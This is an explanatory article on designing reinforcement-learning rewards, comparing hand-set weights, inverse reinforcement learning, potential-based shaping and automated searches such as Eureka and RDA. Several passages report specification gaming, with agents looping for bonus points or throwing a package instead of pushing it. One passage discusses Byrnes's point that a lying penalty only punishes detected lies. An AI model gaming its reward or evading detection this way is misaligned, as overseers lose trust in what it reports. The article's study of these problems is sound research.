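# Setting Reward Weights by Hand or Learning Them from Demonstrations, and the Unintended Behaviour That Designed Rewards Produce

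## What a reward function is and what its weights decide

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct actions. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. An engineer can write one by hand, for example by adding points for a success and subtracting them for a collision. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from recorded examples of people or other experts doing the task.

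### Agents, policies and returns

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the current state, which for a robot might be its position and what it is carrying, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward. Training is a search for a good policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy may specify one action per state or give each action a probability.

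Textbooks call the combination of these pieces a Markov decision process. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists five parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

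The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts γ^k times as much as one that arrives immediately. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, and at γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it comes. Engineers commonly pick a value close to 1. The discounted sum of all the rewards is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

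An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return, which is the total reward averaged over chance outcomes. Because training aims to maximize this total rather than each individual reward, the best policy can include a step that earns a low reward if it leads to larger rewards later.

Other fields use the same idea under other names. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out that control engineers minimise a cost, which is a reward with its sign flipped. They add that utility theorists use the term utility, and that researchers in evolutionary computing use fitness, a closely related concept.

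All of this assumes the reward hypothesis, which is that a single number, added up over time, can capture a goal. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite their earlier work, which gives examples of natural preferences that no reward function can express. Researchers who work on reward design mostly set this problem aside and study which number to use.

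### Reward as a weighted sum

For some tasks the reward is easy to choose. A chess program can receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Driving is harder because several things matter at once. Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to find a way to measure each of these and then combine the measurements into one number. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians may each want a different combination.

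The common way to combine them is a weighted sum:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature, a measured quantity such as distance covered or number of collisions. Each w is that feature's reward weight, the number that multiplies it before the terms are added together. The weights determine how much of one feature makes up for a change in another. If each collision reduces the reward by 100 and each minute of driving reduces it by 1, then avoiding a collision raises the total reward only if it adds less than 100 minutes of driving. The weights also depend on the units. An engineer who switches from metres to kilometres has to multiply the distance weight by a thousand to keep the same reward.

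Because the return is a sum of rewards, and each reward is a sum of weighted features, the return equals the sum of each weight times the total amount of its feature that the policy accumulates. Gammelli and colleagues call the list of these totals, discounted and averaged over random outcomes, the policy's feature expectation. Two policies with the same feature expectation earn the same return under every choice of weights, even if their behaviour looks different.

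### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot has to carry a package across a house. It earns 10 for the delivery, loses 1 for every step it takes, and loses w for every vase it breaks. It has three options. The short route takes 4 steps and breaks one vase. The long route takes 8 steps and breaks none. The robot can also stay where it is, which costs nothing and earns nothing. With no discounting (γ = 1), the returns are:

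- short route: 10 − 4 − w = 6 − w
- long route: 10 − 8 = 2
- staying still: 0

The table works these out for several settings of the weights.

| Delivery reward | Vase penalty w | Short route | Long route | Staying still | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | Short route |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Short route |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Long route |
| 10 | 50 | −44 | 2 | 0 | Long route |
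| 7 | 5 | −2 | −1 | 0 | Staying still |

Avoiding the vase takes four extra steps, each with a penalty of 1. The robot therefore takes the short route and breaks the vase if w, the penalty for breaking it, is below 4, and takes the long route if w is above 4. Raising w further doesn't change the robot's behaviour in this house. The short route scores much lower with a penalty of 50 than with a penalty of 5, but the robot takes the long route in both cases.

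A designer who cuts the delivery reward from 10 to 7, as in the last row, may only mean to make deliveries a little less urgent. But with w = 5, both routes now have a negative total reward, so the best policy is to do nothing. This happens even though the vase penalty and the step cost haven't changed, because the effect of each weight depends on all the others.

More exactly, the best behaviour depends on the ratios between the weights. Write D for the delivery reward and c for the cost of a step. The short route beats the long one when w is less than 4c, the long route beats staying still when D is more than 8c, and the short route beats staying still when D is more than 4c + w. Dividing each condition by c leaves only D/c and w/c, so setting the three weights amounts to making two decisions. Tripling all three weights triples every return and keeps the returns in the same order. More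 generally, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that multiplying a reward function by any positive number leaves the optimal actions unchanged.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step, however, can change which behaviour earns the most. If the designer adds 2, perhaps to get rid of some negative numbers, the reward for each step changes from −1 to 1. The long route then earns more than the short one even at w = 0, and wandering about the house for an hour before delivering earns more than either.

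The rule about ratios also has an exception for "soft" policies, which take better options more often without always taking the best. Some training methods produce them by adding a bonus for randomness. For these policies the overall scale of the reward matters, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes. In a standard version, the probability of an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its return. With D = 10 and w = 5, the robot would take the long route about 67% of the time, the short route 24% and neither 9%. If every weight is multiplied by ten, it takes the long route more than 99.9% of the time. The robot also behaves differently at w = 5 and w = 50 under this formula, because at 50 it almost never takes the short route. Unless the text mentions soft policies, "best" here means the option with the highest return, and only the ratios of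 the weights matter.

Discounting can change the answer too, even if the designer thinks of γ as a technical setting. With γ at 0.9, the delivery at the end of the long route is worth about 4.8 instead of 10, while the step penalties along the way still total about 5.7. The long route is then worth less than staying still, and no vase penalty, however large, will make the robot take it.

### What the designer leaves out

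A feature the designer never thought of has a weight of zero. In the first row of the table, w = 0 could mean that the designer considered vases and decided they were worthless, but more likely nobody mentioned them. Either way, the robot breaks the vase to save four steps, and would break it to save one. Knox and colleagues make the general point that outcomes left out of a reward function have no effect on the reward.

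Such an omission can stay hidden for a long time. If the vase were on the longer route, a robot with w = 0 would never break it, and an engineer watching would have no reason to suspect a problem.

In practice the implicit weight may not be zero. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, whose robot recognises terrain with a trained classifier. She rewards the robot for reaching its target quickly and keeping off the grass. Then it meets lava, which neither Alice nor the classifier has a category for. The classifier's output for lava is meaningless, so the reward for crossing it is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in.

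### The true objective and the proxy

The reward Alice wrote down differs from what she wanted. The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy reward is what the designer writes down to stand in for the true objective, and it may differ from that objective. This gap is usually unintended, but designers sometimes introduce one on purpose. Reward shaping, for example, adds extra reward for intermediate steps to make learning faster.

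Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, following earlier work, describe the designer's task using four elements: a true reward function, a model of the world in which the designer expects the agent to operate, a set of proxy rewards to choose from, and a model of how the agent will behave when given each one. The designer's job is to pick a proxy that leads the agent to behave in ways that score well on the true reward. The proxy can differ from the true reward as long as it produces good behaviour in the world the designer had in mind.

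Suppose the owner of the delivery robot's house values a vase at 50 steps. A designer who sets w = 5 has the weight wrong by a factor of ten, but the robot still does exactly what the owner would like, so its behaviour in this house doesn't reveal the error. In a second house, the long route takes 12 steps and everything else is the same, so the long route is worth −2. With w = 5 the short route is worth 1, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase. With w = 50 the robot stays where it is, which is the right choice under the owner's real values.

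Specification gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on the stated reward without achieving the true objective. If the delivery robot earns its 10 points whenever the package touches the doormat, and the episode does not end there, the best policy is to keep lifting the package and putting it down again forever. Each repetition takes two steps and earns another 10 points, for a net gain of 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a similar textbook example, a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more.

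The first half of the definition separates specification gaming from incompetence. A robot that bumps into walls and never finds the door also fails to achieve the true objective, but its return is poor, and more training may fix that. More training does not fix the robot on the doormat, because it is already doing what the reward function rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a separate term, negative side effect, for damage that follows from leaving something out of the reward, such as the broken vase or the drive into the lava. The distinction is useful but not sharp. When the true objective includes intact vases, a robot that breaks one to save steps also fits the definition of specification gaming.

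### Four ways to arrive at a reward

The most direct approach is a hand-set reward, a short formula in which the designer chooses every feature and weight. The designer trains an agent, watches what it does, and changes the numbers if the behaviour looks wrong. For the delivery robot, that might mean starting with a delivery reward of 7, finding that the robot doesn't move, and raising the reward to 10.

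In a second approach, software adjusts the reward. The designer specifies which rewards are allowed, such as any combination of the three weights, and separately writes a test of the agent's overall behaviour, such as the share of a hundred trial runs that end with a package delivered and no vase broken. A program then tries different weights, trains an agent with each set, scores the agents on the test and keeps the weights that did best. People still have to define success, but they define it for whole runs and leave the program to find step-by-step rewards that lead to it.

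Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a set of demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person or other expert doing the task, and infers a reward function that would explain them. This requires a demonstrator model, an assumption that links a person's reward to their behaviour, for example that they usually pick the better option. If people always choose the option with the highest return, then a vase must be worth at least 4 steps to someone who carries the package by the long route, and a delivery at least 8. Behaviour cloning, by contrast, simply copies the demonstrator. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to cross a city from an expert's routes. Cloning might teach it to turn right at a particular junction, which wouldn't help at a junction the expert never visited. IRL would look for what the expert's routes have in common, such as higher speed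 limits and fewer stop signs, and the robot could then plan its own routes with the same qualities.

The fourth approach, inverse reward design, starts with a reward that someone has already written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as "an observation about the intended reward, rather than the definition". The method infers the true objective from the written reward and the setting it was written for, assuming that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in that setting. Suppose the designer tested the delivery robot in a building without vases and wrote a reward that never mentions them. Every value of w would have produced the same behaviour in that building, so the omission is not evidence that vases are worthless. A robot using this method therefore still has a range of possible values for w when it first encounters a vase. If it also plans cautiously, it takes the long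 route, which is worth 2 for any value of w.

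## The case for writing the reward by hand

A designer who writes a reward by hand rarely gets it right the first time. The usual procedure is a loop. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* describes it in four steps: write a candidate reward, pick a learning algorithm, train a policy, and, if the policy looks wrong, change the reward and train again.

Suppose an engineer wants a simulated car to cross a town. She picks two features, distance covered and collisions, and guesses weights of 1 point per metre and −100 per collision. The first trained car brakes hard enough to injure a passenger, so she adds a penalty for sharp braking. The second car stops at a busy junction and stays there, because pulling out risks a collision and waiting carries no penalty. She adds a small penalty for every second and trains a third car. Each round takes a full training run, and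 she judges the result largely by watching it.

Of 24 expert practitioners whom Knox and his co-authors surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. All eight driving papers whose authors described their process by email had also used trial and error. Experts often make mistakes when they work this way, but a hand-written reward has advantages that are hard to get otherwise.

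### What a written reward makes possible

People can check a written reward before training an agent on it. In one of Knox's examples, a car earns 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. This ranks the three outcomes correctly, but a policy that completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10% earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 per trip, more than the parked car. Driving earns more than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six.

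A regulator who knows nothing about machine learning can see that this is far too many crashes. It is also easy to work out that a break-even point of one crash in a million trips requires a crash penalty of about 10 million. Many learned rewards consist of a neural network's parameters, which nobody can read or edit in this way.

Checking is easier still if the total reward has a meaning in ordinary language, and Knox advises designers to aim for that. If an agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal, its total reward is minus the number of steps it took. If it gets 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, its expected total reward is its probability of winning.

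A written reward also needs no demonstrator, which matters most when no person does the task well enough to imitate. A reward for winning at Go contains no Go strategy, so human strategy doesn't limit what the agent can find. Knox argues that a well-formulated reinforcement learning problem can lead to performance far beyond what people can demonstrate, or even recognise when comparing two attempts. His examples of success include Go, chess, poker and data-centre cooling. He concedes that learning from long-term reward is harder to get working than learning from demonstrations.

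Games suit hand-written rewards best because a program can check exactly who won, whereas driving has no such test. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traces both the main attraction of the method and its main difficulty to the agent's search for the highest reward. That search can find solutions that experts didn't know about, but if the reward is wrong, it can also lead to behaviour that nobody wanted.

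### Reward what you want, not how to get it

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, advise designers to reward what they want the agent to achieve, not how they think it should achieve it. For example, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Knox points out that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a widely used textbook on artificial intelligence, give almost the same advice.

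Knox illustrates the difference with an agent that has to reach a goal square on a grid as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 per move encodes only that objective. A designer might instead give +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. The agent then earns the most reward by never arriving, because it can repeatedly step away and come back for another point.

A third version gives 0 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other move. This produces the right behaviour as long as the designer knows the route. If someone moves the goal, or the designer has mistaken a dead end for a shortcut, the reward sends the agent the wrong way. The first version has neither problem, because the agent has to find the route for itself.

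Designers depart from this advice mainly because success can be rare. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) explains that a reward that matches the true objective exactly is often sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and a robot that chooses randomly among four directions will follow one particular eight-step route about once in 65,000 attempts. Until the agent succeeds, every policy it tries earns the same reward, so it has nothing to learn from.

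In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured this problem on a small grid crossed by a line of lava with a single gap. The agent could see only nearby squares and earned a reward only at the goal. After training, it rarely fell into the lava, but it ran out of time in more than a fifth of its attempts. In 88% of those failures, it had never got past the lava.

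The common remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards. Knox found it in 13 of 19 papers on autonomous driving, for example as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. Sutton and Barto would rather put the designer's knowledge in the agent's starting policy or in its initial estimates of how much reward each state will lead to. Knox would allow shaping but keep it in a separate function, so that the designer can plot the true return next to the shaped return during training and see whether the agent is improving at the task or only at collecting bonuses.

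### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

In the delivery robot example, the robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 per step, with no discounting. The long route takes 8 steps and passes through a doorway on the fourth. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points every time the robot goes through the doorway in the right direction. An ordinary delivery by this route now earns 5 points instead of 2. But the robot can also step back through the doorway and forward again, losing 2 points and earning 3, for a net gain of 1 each time. With no time limit, it therefore earns the most by going back and forth forever, however large the delivery reward is.

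Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In the best-known later case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect points.

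Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to success. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a state with higher potential and pays the gain back when it returns, much as a hiker who walks in a circle ends up at the same height.

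For the delivery robot, let Φ be 0 before the doorway, 3 beyond it, and 0 once the episode is over. The robot gets 3 for going through the doorway, loses 3 if it goes back, and loses 3 if the episode ends while it is on the far side. The table compares the returns.

| What the robot does | No bonus | Plain bonus at the doorway | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers by the long route | 2 | 5 | 2 |
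| Goes back and forth 10 times, then delivers | −18 | 15 | −18 |
| Stops just past the doorway | −4 | −1 | −4 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The general proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Once discounted, the bonuses for the first three steps are:

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term on each line cancels the second term on the next line. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

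total bonus = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends at step T and the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence this number, because s₀ is where it starts. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The same result holds if the episode never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero as T grows.

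*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that all final states must have a potential of zero when episodes have finite length. Otherwise the agent could gain by finishing in one final state instead of another. Klassen adds that, without discounting, the proof assumes every policy eventually ends the episode.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that every other form of bonus changes the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment's dynamics or rewards therefore can't rely on any other form.

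*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that giving each bonus only once prevents the circling but not every distortion. Suppose the robot's short route is worth 1 because it breaks a vase, and its long route is worth 2. A single bonus of 3 for a checkpoint on the short route raises that route's total reward to 4, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase.

The theorem is also close to Sutton and Barto's remedy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, adding a potential-based bonus has the same effect on learning as using the potential to set the agent's initial value estimates. So a designer can give this kind of hint through the reward after all, and it will act as a first guess that experience can correct.

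### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem covers which policy is best, but not whether training will find it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether training finds the best policy in 160 runs on two grid tasks, one with a wall across the grid and one with the lava. They kept the learning algorithm fixed and changed only the reward.

One version rewarded the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned either task, and nearly all their final attempts ended in loops. The researchers calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares earned about 2.0 in discounted reward, while reaching the goal earned at most 1. When they used the same distance measure in the potential-based formula, most of the agents learned.

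The bonus didn't always speed up learning, though. On the lava task, a potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear improvement over having no bonus, but one based on the shortest path around the obstacles did help. With the larger of two fields of view, agents using the shortest-path potential reached the goal in 93% of their final attempts, against 76% for agents with no bonus. Yet on the wall task with the smaller field of view, 3 of 10 agents with the shortest-path potential never learned, although all 10 without a bonus did. The researchers tested one explanation, but it failed, and the cause is still unknown.

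The straight-line potential also more than doubled the share of early training attempts that ended in lava, from 22.5% to 53.3% with the larger view. The potentials in this experiment were negative everywhere except in final states, where the theorem requires zero. Falling into lava ends the episode, so the step into it raised the potential to zero and earned a bonus. Halfway to the goal, that bonus was about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the bonuses add up to the same total whether or not the agent falls into lava, so they give a fully trained agent no reason to choose it. An agent early in training has not yet learned this, and a physical robot might be destroyed while learning it.

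*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a larger problem, a humanoid robot, and found that the potential-based version sped up learning only slightly. But its results depended much less on the size of the bonus, which made the reward easier to tune by hand. This is probably because doubling a potential gives another valid potential, so by the theorem, a badly chosen scale can slow training but can't change which policy is best.

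All this makes shaping safer, but it doesn't help the designer choose the features and weights that express the true objective.

### From objectives to features to weights

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, try to replace guesswork in that choice with a procedure. The designer first lists everything the agent should do, then asks why each item matters, and keeps asking until the answers are things that matter for their own sake. For example, a car should avoid traffic and construction to save time, and avoid tolls and choose fuel-efficient routes to save money. Driving safely and smoothly becomes two objectives, few collisions and little discomfort for passengers.

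Next, the designer chooses a measurement for each objective, such as trip duration in seconds for time. If an agent could game a measurement, Shi and Knox recommend using several, chosen so that an agent can do well on all of them only by coming close to the real objective. This step is hard even in their own example. The measure they suggest for collisions, peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), could miss a car hitting a pedestrian, because a heavy car may barely slow down.

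Items on the list usually overlap. For example, a traffic jam affects both time and fuel. The designer draws a diagram of which variables cause which, and an algorithm picks the cheapest set that accounts for everything on the list. A variable can be left out if the set already accounts for all of its causes. This is meant to keep the reward from counting the same thing twice.

The designer sets the weights last and doesn't have to guess them. Software generates pairs of outcomes and asks a person which is better. Suppose the delivery robot's owner values a vase at somewhere between 0 and 64 steps. The software first asks whether a delivery 32 steps sooner would be worth a broken vase. If the owner says no, a vase is worth more than 32 steps, and the next question uses 48. Six answers narrow the range to a single step. With more features, each answer rules out some of the possible combinations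 of weights, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

Because the software generates the outcomes, it can always ask about the trade-off that is still most uncertain, and it never asks a question that earlier answers have settled. But it cannot detect a mistaken answer. If the owner misreads the first question and says yes, the software discards every value above 32 and never returns to them. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it is unknown how often people would make such mistakes or whether the resulting rewards train good agents. The procedure still keeps the main advantage of a hand-set reward, a short formula that anyone can inspect.

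### Reward function design as a research field

Steven Byrnes, in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, argues that researchers have neglected the design of reward functions. He calls them "a tiny part of the source code, with a massive influence" on what an AI does. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing, received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Swapping the two numbers would have trained it to be an expert at losing. Yet by Byrnes's estimate, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it.

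He thinks a sufficiently powerful agent with the wrong reward function would be indifferent to whether people live or die, and that nobody yet knows what the right one is. To show why the question is hard, he compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. In code they are the same, because the penalty applies only when something detects the lie, even though the first sounds sensible and the second sounds dangerous. The same is true of any feature, so a collision penalty applies only to collisions that the sensors register.

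Byrnes proposes starting with the human brain. He regards innate drives, such as the unpleasantness of pain, as the brain's reward function, and observes that they lead at least some people to feel compassion and follow norms. If researchers understood how, they might be able to design a reward that does the same for an artificial agent. He admits that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain works by reinforcement learning.

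Byrnes's argument supports hand-set rewards only in part. He told a reader that the field should include inverse reinforcement learning as well as reward shaping. He also allows that no suitable reward function may exist, and says that this would be worth knowing. But if he is right about the neglect, the mistakes designers make today are weak evidence of how well they could do with proper methods. Knox similarly tells designers in his lecture that there are no best practices yet.

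### What if the designer forgets something?

The most serious objection to hand-set rewards is that nobody can list everything that matters. A household robot should not break vases, frighten the cat, block the stairs or wake the baby, and the list has no obvious end.

Defenders have several replies, one of which is to use constraints. The designer tells the robot to deliver packages as fast as it can while breaking a vase on at most one trip in a thousand. A common training method then sets the vase penalty automatically, raising it while the robot is over the limit and lowering it when the robot is safely under. In the delivery robot's house, the penalty would settle at around 4, where the two routes are equally good. Roy develops a version of this approach as a more direct way to specify behaviour. People often find it easier to say how many broken vases they would accept than how many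 steps a vase is worth.

Designers can also keep the objectives separate. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use rewards that list a separate number for each objective. Software can then produce policies with different trade-offs, and people choose among them after seeing what each one does. The owner of the delivery robot would choose between a four-step trip that breaks a vase and an eight-step trip that doesn't, and would not have to set w.

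Both methods make it easier to balance the listed features, but neither adds missing ones. If nobody thought of vases, there will be no limit on broken vases and no separate score for them. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem when it works from a fixed list of features.

Only one of these replies, reviewing the trained agent, can reveal a missing feature. When the robot breaks a vase in testing, the designer sees it, adds a penalty and trains again. A written reward suits this repair because the designer can add one term and leave the others unchanged. But the review covers only what happens in the tests, and a designer who forgot about vases may well have tested the robot in a house without any. Having other people furnish the test houses helps, since they will probably forget different things.

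## The case for letting software search for the reward

A program can repeat the trial-and-error loop far more often than a person can, and the result is still a written formula that people can read and edit. The designer's main job is then to write the measure of success that the program uses to compare trained agents.

Such a measure is often easier to write than a reward. It only has to rank agents after training, not guide them while they learn, so a simple success rate may be enough.

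### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, stated the task as a search problem. The designer starts with a learning agent, a range of environments, a set of candidate rewards and a fitness function F, which scores everything the agent does over its lifetime. The optimal reward is

R* = arg max E[F(h)]

where the maximum is over the candidate rewards R, h is the agent's history when it learns from R, and E is the average over environments and chance events. The agent learns from R and never sees F.

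Singh and colleagues found that other choices of the reward R can do better than the obvious one, the fitness F itself. They simulated a creature on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the creature couldn't eat while it was thirsty.

The researchers trained agents on 3,240 rewards, each of which gave a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 per step, or −0.05 if it was also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best purely food-based one penalised thirst, but agents with too strong an incentive to drink didn't eat often enough.

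In a second experiment, the boxes that held the food stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 rewards made opening a box slightly rewarding in itself. Agents trained with this reward practised opening the empty boxes and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, points out that the optimal reward can never do worse on F than a direct translation of F into a reward, as long as that translation is among the candidates. This is true by definition and does not show whether F is the right measure.

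### Why the best reward can differ from the measure

A different reward helps because real agents have limits. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this with a simulated bird that hunted worms at the ends of three corridors and could plan only a certain number of steps ahead. They added a bonus for actions the bird hadn't tried recently, and used search to set the weights. The bonus helped birds that planned a few steps ahead but made no difference to those that could plan eight, which was far enough to reach any worm.

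The effect was larger in a second version, where the bird could see a worm only when it was on top of one. A bird rewarded only for eating caught about 9 worms per million steps, while a bird moving at random would catch about 6,000. With the best weights, the bird caught about 74,500. Those weights valued novelty almost seven times as much as eating.

The search weighted novelty seven times as heavily as worms because those weights got this particular bird to eat, not because anyone wanted novelty that much more. A bird with better eyesight would need different weights. So a reader may easily understand a reward found by search and still learn little about what its designer values.

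The experiments with water and boxes tested every candidate reward, which quickly becomes impractical as features are added. The delivery robot's three weights amount to two ratios, so testing ten values for each ratio would take 100 training runs. A reward with ten features has nine ratios and would take a billion runs. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead adjusted the reward step by step during the agent's lifetime. More recent systems use a language model to suggest which rewards to try.

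### One round of Eureka

The best known of these systems is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which is built around the language model GPT-4. Eureka gives the model a description of the task and the simulator's source code, but no existing reward. The model writes a batch of candidate rewards as short programs. Eureka trains an agent on each candidate, scores the agents on the task's measure of success and keeps the best reward. It then returns that reward to the model with a report on its performance and asks for improved versions.

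*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces a benchmark called BIRD, describes a Eureka run in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, and all eight passed the automatic checks for errors. Eureka trained an agent on each for a million steps. The best agent pressed the button in 89% of its attempts and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best reward and showed the model how the values of that reward's terms, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then wrote a revised version.

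The same model wrote all eight rewards from the same instructions, so it evidently couldn't predict which would work. A human designer who writes one reward and trains one agent runs a similar risk of picking one that fails.

The report on individual terms helps because a success rate alone doesn't show what to change. If a penalty stays the same throughout training, for example, the agent may not be responding to it. When Ma and colleagues removed the report and sent only the task score, average performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

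The rewards remain readable. In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target position. An early draft of the reward added the raw distance between the fingertips and the object, which rewarded the hand for keeping away from it. A revision corrected this, and a later one added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The result was a weighted sum of rotation (0.5), closeness (0.3) and spinning (−0.2).

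In the original experiments, Eureka ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, so it trained 400 agents per task. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The comparison favours Eureka somewhat, because Eureka chose its rewards using the same measure on which they were compared.

On one group of tasks, most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few that correlated negatively trained much better agents than the experts' rewards did. Eureka also did better when it started from an expert's reward than from nothing, even if that reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. If so, designers should choose the features and let a program set the weights.

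### When success is hard to measure

Eureka needs a measure of success to start, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not fully match what people want. When they replaced the automatic report with a person's comments on how a simulated humanoid ran, the resulting agent was a little slower, but a large majority of 20 people preferred its gait.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* that writing the measure may also be no easier than writing the reward. Most people can recognise a driver who wins races with good sportsmanship, but few could write a formula that identifies one. Their system therefore uses a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, to compare trained drivers in pairs. A person then comments on the winner of each round. The system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level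 racing program with a reward that experts had refined by hand.

Even a simple measure can miss part of the task. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking to a package, standing behind it and pushing it to a target while staying in contact with it. The benchmark counted success as the package reaching the target, and Eureka found a reward that taught the robot to throw the package there. This is specification gaming in which both the measure of success and the reward are flawed.

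The RDA system splits the instruction into subtasks. A vision-language model looks at recordings of each trained agent, scores every subtask and explains what went wrong. In one round, the robot pushed the package by leaning its torso on it, and the model reported that the hands were barely touching the package. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the package by a measure of contact from both hands, so the robot earned nothing for pushing it without using its hands.

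In an early round, the robot delivered the package every time but scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction. Later rounds raised that score to 0.68. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 for following instructions, against 0.47 for Eureka, while its success rate of 0.42 was slightly lower than Eureka's. But another vision-language model gave the scores for following instructions, and it may miss some of the same errors as the model that guided the search.

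Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, found signs of this problem in a similar system. They were trying to close the "behavioural gap", as when a robot dog told to trot pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the back ones. When the task was to make a four-legged robot walk sideways like a crab, a video model scored their system 4.44 out of 5 and a rival 2.72. But the researchers' measurements of foot contact showed that the rival matched the requested gait more closely, at 65% against 48%, although the rival's results varied widely. Human raters gave ROOT at most a modest advantage, preferring its results to those of other systems in 51–63% of comparisons.

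### How much the details of the search matter

Developers have refined Eureka's basic loop in many ways, but they usually tested their changes on different tasks with different models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods, including Eureka and RDA, on 21 simulated robot tasks, using the same language models and training procedure for every method. Five of the methods trained 40 agents per search, while the sixth, CARD, trained only four.

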